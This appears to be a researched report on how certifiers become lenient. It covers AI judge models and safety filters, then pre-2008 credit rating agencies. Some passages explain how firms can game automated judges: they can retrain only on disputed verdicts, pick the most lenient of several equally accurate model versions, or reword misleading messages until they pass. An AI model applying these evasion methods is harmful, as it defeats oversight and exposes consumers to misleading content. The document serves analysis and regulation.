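U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, capped the alerts from its anti-money-laundering software based on how many staff it had (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018). When it investigated some of the transactions that fell outside the limits, it regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of them, and in some tests as many as 80%, but it stopped testing instead of lowering the thresholds. The bank later re-examined six months of transactions, which generated 24,179 more alerts and led it to file 2,121 more reports. U.S. Bank hid the limits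 from its regulator and agreed to pay $528 million, but another firm could set the same cap openly, as a sensible way to manage its workload.

Some models on the market also combine low false-alarm rates with poor detection. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that screen content, found that four purpose-built filters raised fewer false alarms on average than general-purpose models. Of the four, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. The benchmark does not show why their developers chose that balance.

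### Correcting only the disputed verdicts

A firm can leave the threshold at 0.10 and still make the model more lenient by increasing the share of lawful examples in its training data. Elkan proves that, for an ideal learner, multiplying the number of lawful examples has the same effect as multiplying the threshold's odds by the same factor. A threshold of 0.10 is odds of 1 to 9, so doubling the lawful examples is equivalent to raising the threshold to odds of 2 to 9, or about 0.18.

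Suppose the lender's model was trained on a typical month's messages, 900 lawful and 100 misleading. The next month, it raises 143 false alarms. Marketers dispute all of them, reviewers rightly agree, and an engineer adds the 143 messages to the training data, labeled "lawful". Nobody disputes the 16 false passes, because their writers are happy and the reviewers never see them. The engineer also leaves out the 84 messages that the model blocked correctly, because those verdicts need no correction.

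The additions are few compared with the 900 lawful examples, but because they all resemble violations, they double the number of lawful examples among messages suspicious enough to block. The number of misleading examples in that group hasn't changed, so the retrained model halves the odds it gives that any such message is misleading. This has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.18. The model now produces only 80 false alarms, and it catches 74 misleading messages instead of 84.

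If the lender repeats this every month, the model catches 67 after the second round and 62 after the third. After nine rounds it catches 44, with an effective threshold of 0.53. The lender would have chosen the same threshold out of self-interest, even though every label added was correct. The drift comes from which cases the engineer collected. If the engineer had also added the correctly blocked messages each month, the proportions would have stayed the same and the model would not have drifted.

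Real training does not always match the theory. Elkan argues that changing the balance of examples has little effect on some standard methods, and recommends leaving the data alone and setting the threshold openly. *TWGuard* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned safety filter had a false-alarm rate of 0.2% after training on a natural mix, in which safe examples outnumber unsafe ones, and 1.7% after training on a balanced mix. The direction fits the theory, but the paper describes the overall differences between versions as relatively small.

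The lender's usual checks would not reveal the drift. The share of blocked messages that are really misleading rises from 37% at the start to 76% after nine rounds, so a manager who samples blocked messages will conclude that the model has improved. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same problem in research on job adverts. When a language model labelled a post as remote work, the advert's text supported the label about 95% of the time. A researcher who checked only those posts would have been satisfied, but would not have seen the remote jobs that the model missed, and those distorted the study's results. Somebody has to read messages that the model cleared to find false passes.

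### Choosing among equally accurate versions

An engineer who sets up a judge model usually tries several versions, with different instructions, training runs or underlying models. If the versions' pass rates (the share of messages each one clears) follow a bell curve, the most lenient version's pass rate will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean with two versions, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. The gain grows in the same way for a seller shopping among honest raters.

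Suppose ten versions are equally accurate and their pass rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The most lenient version's pass rate will then be about 3 points above the average, so it will pass 31 more of the lender's 1,000 messages. Since its total number of errors is the same, it must make about 15 fewer false alarms and 15 more false passes. If the average version lets through 16 misleading messages, this one lets through 31. An engineer who knows the versions are equally accurate might reasonably choose this one because it annoys marketers least, without looking for leniency.

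Trying more versions brings diminishing returns, since the best of 100 is only about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Part of the best version's lead over the average on a small test set will be luck, and will disappear on new messages. Still, trying ten sets of instructions on one model is much easier than arranging trials with ten vendors, and the firm can make its versions as different as it likes.

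Equally accurate judges can differ a good deal in leniency. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, built 60 judges from ten models, three lengths of instructions and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge saw 600 exam questions with a model's answer and the correct one, and decided whether the model's answer was right. Their accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. With minimal instructions, 81.3% of the judges' errors were false passes, compared with 52.4% with long, detailed instructions. At the average error rate of 3.5%, that difference changes the pass rate by about 2 percentage points.

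Changing the model mattered more than changing the instructions. On questions where at least 90% of the judges agreed but not all did, some models' errors were all false passes and others' were all false alarms. On the 47 most ambiguous questions, two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Whether an advert is misleading is often closer to an ambiguous question than to an exam answer with a key, so the room for selection in compliance may be larger than the overall figures suggest. (The study took most of its correct verdicts from the judges' own near-unanimous votes, which makes its accuracy figures less certain.)

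Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short instructions and cheap models, because these barely reduce accuracy, and advise checking the direction of errors. A firm that followed the first recommendation without checking the errors would tend to end up with a more lenient judge. They also suggest combining two or three models, which would reduce what a firm could gain by choosing a particular one.

A firm has more scope to select among training runs when the error rate is higher. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a result that two models trained independently in the same way disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. The lender's model makes 159 errors a month at a threshold of 0.10, so a model retrained in the same way could give a different verdict on roughly that many messages.

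Developers select among private results when the rules allow it. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about 2 standard deviations too high. Some of Meta's versions may have been better than others, so chance may not explain all of its gain.

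Selection can also affect a firm's claims about itself. Suppose the lender uses a judge model to show that its adverts to poorer customers are no more misleading than the rest. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested this kind of comparison on 37 labelling tasks from published social science. By choosing among 18 models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could hide a real difference in 98.1% of cases and produce a false one in 94.4%. Even a researcher who picked a reasonable configuration without trying to get a particular result reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and half the time with small ones.

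### Conduct that adapts to the judge

Even if the judge model stays the same, marketers can adapt their messages to it. When a draft fails, they can reword it and try again. Some rewordings will fix the problem, and others will only hide it. At a threshold of 0.10, the lender's model clears 16% of misleading messages. If each cosmetic rewording had an independent 16% chance of passing, about half of the misleading messages would get through within four attempts.

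Companies already write for machine readers. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, used machine downloads of companies' filings to estimate how many of their readers were algorithms. After researchers published a list of words that algorithms could count as negative in financial texts, measured negativity fell in filings with more machine readers. An earlier version, *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, reports that these companies avoided words that algorithms count as negative more than they avoided words that only dictionaries for human readers count as negative. This is good evidence that companies adapt their wording to the reader, though choosing a less negative word is not a violation.

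He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulates firms that adapt their conduct as well as their wording to rules written for computers to apply. In each simulated market, 80 firms choose among seven strategies, from exceeding the rule to openly breaking it, over 240 periods. They learn by trial and error and by copying profitable rivals. He ran each of five regulatory regimes 30 times and counted the firms whose conduct was barely legal. He measured conduct separately from the score that the regulator sees, because a more precise score can make firms appear to cluster near the legal limit even if their conduct hasn't changed.

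When rules went from vague to computable, the share of firms clustered just inside the limit rose from 36.7% to 41.1%, and an index of consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202. A regulator that adjusted the limit and the audit rate in response to harm reduced the index to 0.194 but had no reliable effect on clustering. Another regime kept the same audit budget but made audits less predictable and intervened when there were signs of actual harm. It reduced clustering to 38.0% and the harm index to 0.177. Most of the benefit came from checking for actual harm. The index was 0.197 without that check and 0.179 without the less predictable audits.

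He chose the costs, harms and learning rules instead of estimating them from real firms, so the simulation shows only that these assumptions are enough to produce gaming. The assumptions partly build it in, because "computable" rules in the model are clearer but also let firms adjust faster and copy each other more readily. When He changed only the precision of the regulator's score, making it more precise, the share just inside the line was 37.6%, barely above the figure for vague rules. The paper's small p-values show that the result holds across random runs of the simulation, not across real markets. Even the best regime only brought harm back to about its level under vague rules.

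The finding about outcomes is probably the most useful one for judge models, because complaints and refunds are harder to game than a score. A firm that runs its own judge can test as many drafts as it likes, so it can find the passing line more easily than in most of He's markets.

### When a regulator can keep bad providers out

A regulator could respond by making it unprofitable to submit a bad product. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study when this can keep every non-compliant AI provider out of the market while every compliant one still enters. The regulator in their model cannot inspect the software, only test results. It charges an entry fee and grants a licence that caps the provider's earnings based on those results. The aim is for all compliant providers, and no others, to expect to earn more than the fee.

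An ordinary pass/fail test can fail because providers of bad products may still profit from taking it. Suppose it passes 5% of non-compliant products and a licence is worth £1 million. Submitting a bad product then has an expected payoff of £50,000, so bad providers have a reason to apply if the fee is any lower. With a fee of £10,000, a provider could submit 20 borderline versions for £200,000 and, if the results were independent, have a 64% chance that at least one passed. But a very strict test may fail so many good products that their providers stay away too.

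Singh, Rodemann and colleagues prove that the perfect outcome is possible only if mixing failing products can never produce a passing one. There is also a technical condition about borderline cases. A standard like the one O'Keefe and Frazier suggest would allow error rates of at most 1% in each direction. A strict judge model with 0.2% false passes and 1.6% false alarms would fail, as would a lenient one with the reverse. But a vendor that sends each case to one of the two at random would have 0.9% of each error, and would pass.

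Any licence that admits this mixture must also admit at least one of the two models in it. If the vendor expects to earn no more than the fee with either model, the same is true when it picks between them by coin toss. The regulator must therefore let in at least one failing model or turn away a vendor that meets the standard. The same problem affects most checklists in which a product has to pass every item, including rules that require good results for every group.

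One solution is a single limit on a weighted total of the errors, such as nine times the false passes plus the false alarms. A mixture of two products that exceed such a limit always exceeds it too. However, a very good result on one kind of error can then make up for a bad result on the other. Another solution is to prohibit the mixtures as well, but this excludes some providers that comply.

The theorem assumes that providers act alone and maximise their expected profit. It also assumes that the regulator gets honest test evidence, so the theorem offers no protection if the firm chooses which cases the regulator sees. The paper's list of risks includes entry costs that favour large companies and a badly chosen standard that gains undeserved credibility from the mathematics.

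### How the standard falls step by step

Each of these effects could stop after one round if the standard stayed fixed, but supervisors and vendors often compare firms with each other instead. Suppose a supervisor investigates any lender whose pass rate is more than 3 percentage points above the previous year's industry average. All lenders start with a threshold of 0.10 and clear 77% of their messages. One lender loosens its model as far as the limit allows and gets its campaigns out faster. If its rivals follow, the average rises by 3 points, and so does the next year's limit.

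After five years the lenders clear 92% of messages. Each lets through 47 misleading messages a month instead of 16, yet no lender has ever exceeded the limit. The early steps look harmless because only 3 of the 30 extra messages that each lender clears in the first year are misleading. By the fifth year, about 10 of the extra 30 are.

How far the standard falls depends on how many firms follow. If half the lenders stay at a 77% pass rate, they hold the average to 80%, and the looser lenders stop at 83%. If nine in ten follow, the looser lenders continue until they pass about 94%, the rate at their preferred threshold of 0.53. There is little evidence on which case is more realistic. In He's simulation, removing the extra imitation that comes with computable rules reduced clustering only from 41.3% to 40.5%, but none of the simulated regimes compared firms with an industry average.

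Firms that share software could all come to apply a looser standard without deciding to imitate each other. If a vendor retrains one model each year on all its clients' recent approvals, any loosening in those approvals reaches every client with the next update. A rising pass rate would not prove that this had happened, because marketers may be writing better messages. Running the first year's messages through each new version would separate the two explanations, because those messages stay the same.

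## Credit rating agencies: the documentary record

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. AAA is the top grade, BBB is the lowest that counts as "investment grade", and anything below that is "junk". In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that assembled mortgage bonds paid the agencies to rate them, could run the agencies' software themselves, and needed high ratings because the law rewarded bonds that had them. After the bonds failed, investigators obtained thousands of internal emails, so more is known about how these agencies worked than about almost any other certifiers.

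### From subscribers to issuers

John Moody began grading railway bonds in 1909 and sold the grades to investors in printed manuals. Bradshaw (2021) notes in *Credit Rating Agencies* that some Federal Reserve banks were using ratings to evaluate their own portfolios as early as 1930. Around the same time, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, began treating bonds rated BBB or higher more favourably.

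Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed within a few years. One explanation is the photocopier, which let investors share a single purchased manual. Another is the 1970 bankruptcy of the railway company Penn Central, which frightened investors and made sound companies willing to pay for proof that they were safer. A third is that regulation had made ratings nearly indispensable to issuers. The rules dated from the 1930s, so they don't explain why the change came when it did, and Penn Central doesn't explain why the agencies never switched back. The causes probably worked together. If copying was the main cause, charging investors again would leave less money for ratings. If the main cause was regulation, issuers would still need good grades no matter who paid.

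The legal weight of ratings then grew. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, tied brokers' capital requirements to the grades of "nationally recognized" agencies, initially Moody's, S&P and Fitch. By the 2000s ratings helped determine how much capital a bank had to hold, and some pension funds could not own bonds rated as junk. According to the GAO, Congress's auditor, the SEC gained formal oversight of the agencies only through an Act of 2006. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the law still barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of the agencies' models.

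The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations produced most of the public record on credit rating agencies. Its *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010) contains a day of sworn testimony from current and former agency staff. The subcommittee's Democratic chairman and senior Republican issued a 635-page final report in 2011.

### Building a bond to fit the model

To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims, called tranches, on the borrowers' payments. The top tranche is paid first and the bottom one absorbs the first losses. A rating agency uses a model to estimate how much the pool could lose in a bad downturn, and requires enough lower tranches to absorb that loss before it rates the rest AAA. A $1 billion pool yields $800 million of AAA bonds if the agency requires a 20% cushion, and $820 million if it requires 18%. AAA bonds sell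 for more, so the bank has a reason to argue for a smaller cushion.

Banks then pooled the tranches too. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) might hold BBB tranches from 100 mortgage pools, divided into new tranches so that much of the CDO could be rated AAA.

S&P licensed its mortgage model, LEVELS, to lenders and banks, and CDO arrangers could also run the agencies' CDO models. This access helped issuers learn the standard and meet it, but it also let a bank change the mix of loans and rerun the model until the deal just passed. A model that is right on average then becomes too lenient on the deals it is used to rate. Suppose a model uses only credit scores and loan sizes, and correctly predicts that 10% of a certain kind of loan will default. Half of these loans come from careful lenders and default at a rate of 6%, while the other half come from careless lenders and default at a rate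 of 14%. If a bank buys only the careless lenders' loans, its pool gets the same rating but has a default rate 40% higher than the model predicts.

S&P's handling of Fremont, a subprime lender that served borrowers with poor credit records, shows that such blind spots existed. In January 2007 an analyst working on a Goldman Sachs deal full of Fremont loans asked two senior colleagues whether the loans' poor performance called for special treatment. One replied that S&P did not treat Fremont's loans any differently. The other asked only whether the credit scores were current, and told the analyst to go ahead after hearing that they were. Both agencies gave AAA ratings to five tranches backed by Fremont mortgages that spring, and all five later fell to junk. The emails don't show that Goldman chose the loans because of this blind spot.

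The models also affected which loans were made. As The New York Times reported in 2008, the agencies in practice set the standards for which loans Wall Street could repackage, and so for which borrowers could get a mortgage.

Some arrangers gave the model false inputs. The arranger of Delphinus, a 2007 CDO, sent S&P a portfolio with about 25 placeholder assets. According to an S&P analyst's email, the arranger replaced them within 24 hours with real assets that made the portfolio worse. S&P and Moody's rated Delphinus AAA and downgraded it about six months later. Improving the model would not have solved this problem, because its inputs did not describe the portfolio being sold.

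### Updates that would have cost business

Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the firm did not keep its model, LEVELS, up to date with the loan data it had. The 1996 version was based on about 250,000 loans, and the version of late 2002 or early 2003 on about 650,000. By early 2004 his analysts had studied 2.8 million loans and concluded that the model in use understated the risk of some subprime and "Alt-A" loans, a category between subprime and prime. S&P made no adjustment until March 2005 and, as far as Raiter knew, never introduced the version built on the larger data set.

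He said the immediate cause was a shortage of staff and computing. S&P's revenue from mortgage ratings had grown tenfold in ten years and the number of ratings five- or sixfold, but staff had not grown to match. When analysts asked for money to improve the criteria, he said, managers replied that revenues would fall. In a March 2005 email among the Subcommittee's exhibits, Frank Parisi, a director in S&P's mortgage research group, wrote that the new version could have come out months earlier if S&P had not needed to "massage" its subprime and Alt-A figures to protect its market share. Parisi added that S&P had known for some time that its requirements for the lower subprime grades were too weak.

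S&P had a new version of its CDO model by the summer of 2005, but applying it to existing deals would have forced downgrades, and S&P spent more than a year deciding what to do. Staff devised "tolerance bands", within which an old deal could keep its rating even if the new model gave a worse result. The writer of one email predicted that arrangers would be happy to hear that their deals fell inside the band. In another email, from February 2006, the writer conceded that the bands had confused people because S&P had not explained them properly. At least one prospective buyer dropped a deal after S&P confirmed that it was using the old method.

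In July 2006 S&P made its mortgage model much stricter, requiring 40% more protection for subprime bonds rated BBB (for example, a cushion of 7% instead of 5%). S&P applied this only to new bonds. Older bonds with the thinner cushion kept their grade, so the same rating now reflected two different standards. Moody's also strengthened its mortgage model and left existing ratings unchanged. S&P later adopted a rule requiring it to retest rated securities within a year of a model change.

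CDO models also took the ratings of the underlying mortgage bonds as given, so old ratings affected new ones. In September 2007 Eric Kolchinsky, who managed CDO ratings at Moody's, learned that the company was about to severely downgrade subprime bonds from 2006. Banks were still pressing him to rate CDOs that contained such bonds. He thought that using the old ratings would be securities fraud, and when his manager did nothing, he went to a more senior one. Moody's then announced a procedure for marking the bonds down before they entered a CDO. Within two months his manager had moved him to a smaller job with lower pay.

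### Analysts who could overrule the model, and clients who could complain

A rating committee could depart from the model's result. The SEC reported that its staff examined the three big agencies in 2008 and found shortcomings in the rating process at each. One shortcoming, according to Bradshaw, was that analysts made "out of model adjustments" without recording why. Such adjustments can be sensible because models leave things out, but without a written reason nobody can later tell whether an adjustment was a judgement or a favour.

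Emails give some idea of why the agencies made the adjustments. In May 2006 an S&P employee passed on a banker's argument for waiving the one test that a deal had failed. In April 2006 someone at Moody's preferred to keep the protection levels already agreed on a deal because a large change "would be hard to explain to Bear", the investment bank Bear Stearns. In another Moody's message, from October 2006, the sender warned that clients would use each concession against the agency next time. This is a ratchet like the one among the lenders whose limit followed the industry average, except that here the clients kept track of past concessions and cited them.

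Much of the pressure came through market-share targets. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quotes a 2003 review in which Brian Clarkson, later president of Moody's, praised a team for rating 96% of CDOs against a target of 95%. His commercial mortgage team's market share had fallen from 84% to 75%, which he attributed mainly to competitors easing their standards. Few CDO arrangers can have been leaving Moody's out, but Richard Michalek, a former senior analyst there, testified that the threat of losing a deal swayed the agency even when nobody carried it out.

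Michalek also described a meeting soon after Clarkson took over the structured finance group. Clarkson had asked the investment banks which analysts were difficult, and they had named Michalek for making too many comments on deal documents. Clarkson told Michalek he had fired another analyst after similar complaints, then asked for a reason not to fire him too. The banks had in effect helped choose who assessed their deals without switching to another agency.

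In economic models of certifiers, whether a certifier lies depends on how much future income the lie puts at risk, and some rating agency staff reasoned the same way. An S&P employee objected in June 2005 that bending criteria to win a deal put "the entire S&P franchise at risk". But the people making a deal often had shorter time horizons. When an analyst questioned a banker about a deal's terms, the banker answered "IBG-YBG", short for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone".

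In early 2007 an analyst at Moody's discovered a bug in the model for rating constant proportion debt obligations, complex securities that used borrowed money to bet on companies' credit. The bug, presumably an accident, had favoured clients by raising some ratings by between 1.5 and 3.5 notches, or steps on the scale. Moody's fixed the code, but the SEC reported in 2010 that the committee responsible had left the existing ratings unchanged, partly because it feared for the company's reputation. Concern for reputation, which is supposed to keep a certifier honest, gave the committee a reason to hide the error.

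### The downgrades

In July 2007 Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime mortgage bonds within days of each other. On 30 January 2008 S&P downgraded more than 8,000 securities, about 6,300 of them mortgage-backed and 1,900 from CDOs.

Data from BlackRock, an investment firm, show how the top grades had fared by February 2010.

| Securities originally rated AAA | Share rated junk by February 2010 |
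|---|---|
| Backed by subprime mortgages, issued in 2006 | 93% |
| Backed by subprime mortgages, issued in 2007 | 91% |
| Backed by Option ARM mortgages, issued in 2006 and 2007 | 97% |

(An Option ARM lets the borrower pay so little each month that the debt grows.) These figures cover two risky kinds of mortgage in the two worst years, though people often quote them as if they described AAA ratings in general. They leave out company bonds, CDOs and earlier mortgage bonds. A downgrade is a new forecast, not a loss, so a bond can fall to junk even if investors eventually get most of their money back. Still, AAA securities had historically had an expected loss below 0.05%, and Raiter and Kolchinsky testified that the grade should last for the life of the deal. Michalek disagreed, since some AAA bonds do fall quickly, but he accepted that a downgrade after six months, as with Delphinus, was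 not supposed to happen. The ratings were badly wrong, but the percentages don't show why.

### Error, bad data and house prices

An honest agency could have greatly underestimated the risk of a CDO. Suppose a CDO holds 100 mortgage tranches, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its top tranche is safe unless more than 20 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than 20 fail is less than one in ten million. If all 100 would fail together in a national fall in house prices, the chance is one in 20. The same model with the same data on each loan can give either answer, depending on how closely it assumes failures are linked, and the United States had not had a nationwide fall in house prices since the 1930s. Banks that built CDOs lost enormous sums on the top tranches they had kept, which is hard to explain if everyone knew the ratings were false.

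Moody's had also commented publicly on weaker lending standards since 2003. Michael Kanef, one of its managing directors, told the Senate that it had raised its loss forecasts for subprime pools by about 30% between 2003 and 2006, though this increase was far too small. In September 2005, S&P published an article about who would be hurt when the housing market broke. These warnings weaken the claim that nobody could imagine trouble. But believing that houses are overpriced does not show that a particular cushion against losses is too thin, and many of the most alarmed S&P emails came from a group that assessed the companies collecting mortgage payments, not from the people who built the model.

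The agencies also blamed poor data. They had little historical data on the new kinds of mortgage, and some of the data banks sent them was false. Arturo Cifuentes, who rated CDOs at Moody's in the late 1990s, did not accept this as an excuse. His group also lacked data when it rated the first CDOs of emerging-market debt, so it made cautious assumptions and tested how much the rating would change if they were wrong. He testified that those deals did well. Missing data is a reason to be uncertain, but it doesn't explain why the agencies' guesses favoured the issuer or why S&P didn't use its data on 2.8 million loans.

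Moody's graded bonds by expected loss and S&P by the probability of default, yet their AAA ratings agreed remarkably often. Cifuentes also wondered whether the agencies were matching each other to protect market share. A more innocent explanation is that an arranger with both models can shrink the top tranche until it passes both. The two agencies will then agree on nearly every deal, including bad ones.

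It would be too simple to choose between error and incentive, since the same firm can make honest mistakes and then correct them selectively.

S&P's clients questioned its criteria every month because, as an employee wrote in June 2005, they did not like the outcome. Nobody whose pay came from the fee had the same reason to report a rating that was too high. The pattern is the same as in the case of the lender that retrained its model only on disputed verdicts. Kolchinsky thought much of the loosening at Moody's happened this way. To his knowledge, senior managers never ordered anyone to lower a standard, but managers who lost market share expected to lose their jobs. It was also easy to find reasons for a change during the boom because the loans were performing so well.

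### What emails and settlements can prove

Parisi's email shows that at least one S&P director connected the delay to market share in March 2005, more than two years before the mass downgrades. Such emails can establish what someone knew and when, but they are poor evidence of how common a practice was, because investigators chose the exhibits from a far larger collection.

Documents can also mislead when quoted only in part. In June 2007 a Merrill Lynch banker agreed to Moody's fee for a deal on the understanding that Moody's would work towards "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". After assembling its exhibits, the Subcommittee learned of a longer version of the exchange, in which Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of any discussion of fees. The banker plainly tried to link the fee to the ratings, but the exchange does not show that the attempt worked.

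Jokes also need careful interpretation. An S&P employee wrote in an instant message that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The remark became famous, but it shows one person's contempt for the process and is little evidence about any particular rating. An S&P email from July 2007 got less attention. Its writer had never seen a more ethical organisation and thought greed played little part in S&P's motives, but added that if S&P ever collapsed as the auditor Arthur Andersen had, the cause would be arrogance.

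Raghavan (2019), in *Rating Analyst Degrees of Freedom*, argues that even a full record may not establish motive. An analyst building a model has to choose which data to include and which statistical method to use, and each choice can be defended afterwards. He borrows the point from psychology, where a simulation found that researchers who exploited four ordinary kinds of flexibility could get a "significant" result from random data 61% of the time. Raghavan argues that regulators who must prove bad faith will rarely be able to tell it from an honest mistake, but he does not claim that bias caused the rating failures.

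The US Justice Department brought cases against S&P and Moody's, and both companies settled. S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. Moody's agreed in January 2017 to pay about $864 million to the department, 21 states and the District. Neither company admitted breaking the law, and no court tested the evidence. The sums reflect what each side expected from a trial, so they don't measure how far ratings were inflated.

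The statements of fact that the companies signed are stronger evidence than the sums they paid. S&P acknowledged that business concerns had affected decisions about its models, which supports the most important point in Parisi's email. Moody's acknowledged that, starting in 2001, it had used a more lenient standard than its published one for some top-rated mortgage securities, without announcing the change to the market. Bad data and a mistaken view of house prices could explain a wrong forecast of losses, but not why Moody's let some AAA bonds carry more expected loss without disclosing it.

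## Credit rating agencies: the statistical studies

Emails and settlements concern particular people and deals. To measure how common and how large rating inflation is, economists have compared thousands of ratings with an estimate of what an honest agency would have given. Nobody knows a bond's true risk, so they base the estimate on evidence such as another agency's rating of the same bond, the agency's own model, or later downgrades and defaults. Any of these can mislead, and much of the disagreement is about which to trust.

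### Before and after issuers paid

S&P's switch from charging investors to charging issuers in July 1974 comes close to a natural experiment, because Moody's had switched four years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. A change in the economy would have moved both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why the gap closed.

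The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate investors demanded by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or with lower credit quality, where a conflict of interest would be strongest.

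But a higher rating can also be more accurate. An issuer that hires an agency may give it confidential information, so S&P could have raised some ratings because it had learned good news. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, finds support for this. After Moody's and S&P began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to ratings that investors paid for. When an issuer-paid agency gave the more optimistic rating, the company tended to earn higher profits later.

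The pattern Jiang and colleagues found isn't conclusive, because confidential information is probably most useful for weaker borrowers, and higher fees can pay for more work. Confidential information should also include bad news, though an issuer can choose what to share. Both findings could be true, since an agency can get better at ranking borrowers while rating all of them slightly too high. Both also depend on decisions two companies made in the early 1970s, so anything else that changed at S&P in 1974 could have affected the results.

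### Adjustments beyond the model

An agency's ratings of CDOs, which are securities built from slices of other debt, can be checked against the agency's own model, without relying on a competitor. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) uses one large agency's data on 916 CDOs to compare the share of each deal that the agency rated AAA with the share that its model supported.

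According to the 2009 version of the paper, the model was conventional, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of a simple simulation that Griffin and Tang built. The correlation between the model's AAA share and the actual share was only 0.49. Analysts had adjusted the share upwards in 84% of deals, and the average adjustment added 12.1% of the deal to the AAA tranche.

Analysts increased the AAA share most for the weakest deals. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA share, analysts raised that share from 42.6% to 69.4%. In the fifth with the largest share, they added almost nothing, and 85.3% of the average deal ended up as AAA. AAA tranches were therefore fairly similar in size even though the deals behind them differed considerably.

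Griffin and Tang checked several factors that the analysts may have known about and the model left out, including insurance and the experience of the CDO's manager, and none of them explained the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades up to July 2009. This is stronger evidence against the idea that the analysts were correcting the model's mistakes, because these deals should then have held up as well as others with the same rating.

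The agency also departed from its published standard for how often a AAA security may default. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA tranches met only its standard for AA, one grade lower. Around the start of that month, most new deals began to meet the AAA standard exactly, but the agency kept applying the looser standard in its follow-up reports on older deals. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the average AAA tranche would have been rated BBB and the 916 deals would have been worth about $86 billion less.

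The study covers one agency and doesn't link the adjustments to fees or particular clients, so it can't show why analysts made them. It also measures performance by downgrades during a single crisis. Still, it offers the closest parallel to a firm overriding its judge model, because it separates the model's result from the published rating and finds that the adjustments made the ratings worse.

### Important clients

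If fees cause leniency, an agency should be most lenient towards the clients that bring it the most business. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested this on 672 mortgage-backed and other asset-backed deals from 1999 to 2011, using 1,404 deal-agency pairs. They measured how much business each issuer gave each agency in the year around the deal. Issuers differed widely in how they split their business among agencies. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same.

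Efing and Hau used this variation to compare how different agencies treated the same issuer, so a bank that sold better bonds would not distort the result. They also adjusted for missed payments on the underlying loans and for protections such as cash reserves. To summarise a deal's ratings in one number, they converted each grade into the extra interest that investors usually demanded for it. The average across the deals was 10 basis points.

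When an issuer gave an agency about four times as much business, its ratings from that agency were better by about 4 basis points, or 41% of the average. On a deal of $1.2 billion, roughly the median size, that is worth about $470,000 a year to the issuer if investors take the ratings at face value. The effect was larger for complex deals with many tranches and during the boom years of 2004 to 2006, as economic models of certifiers predict.

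The method detects only favouritism between clients, so Efing and Hau would have found nothing if an agency had inflated every client's ratings equally. All but 52 of the deals were European, whereas the worst failures were American. The causation may also run the other way, with issuers taking more work to agencies that had already rated them generously. Even then, an agency that expected this reward would have the same reason to be generous.

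Agencies may also favour clients that give them other business. Efing and Hau cite a 2013 study by Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez, who found that banks that gave an agency more securitisation business received better ratings of their own creditworthiness. Agencies also sell services other than ratings, which brought Moody's $1.2 billion in 2015, compared with $2.3 billion from ratings. Since 2010 Indian regulators have required agencies to disclose whether they do other business with the companies they rate. Baghai and Becker used these disclosures to study whether such income influences ratings, and Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* cites their work as evidence that this income remains a source of conflict.

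### Downgrades that would cost the client money

The agencies have argued that any inaccurate ratings were confined to complex securities. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) looked for catering in a much simpler market, bank loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. A table in the loan contract sets the rate for each grade. In 2005 Disney took out a $2.25 billion credit line on these terms. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but one from A to A− would have raised its interest rate by one basis point, adding up to $225,000 a year in interest.

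An agency that ignores its client's interests should be equally willing to make a warranted downgrade, however much it would raise the client's interest rate. Herpfer and Maturana examined 1,988 loans to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, a borrower had a 2.6% chance of a downgrade. When the downgrade would have raised the interest rate by about 12 basis points more than usual, that chance was lower by 0.67 percentage points, or 26%. Over a year, this would cut the chance of a downgrade from about 10% to 7%. When agencies did make a more expensive downgrade, they took about five months longer.

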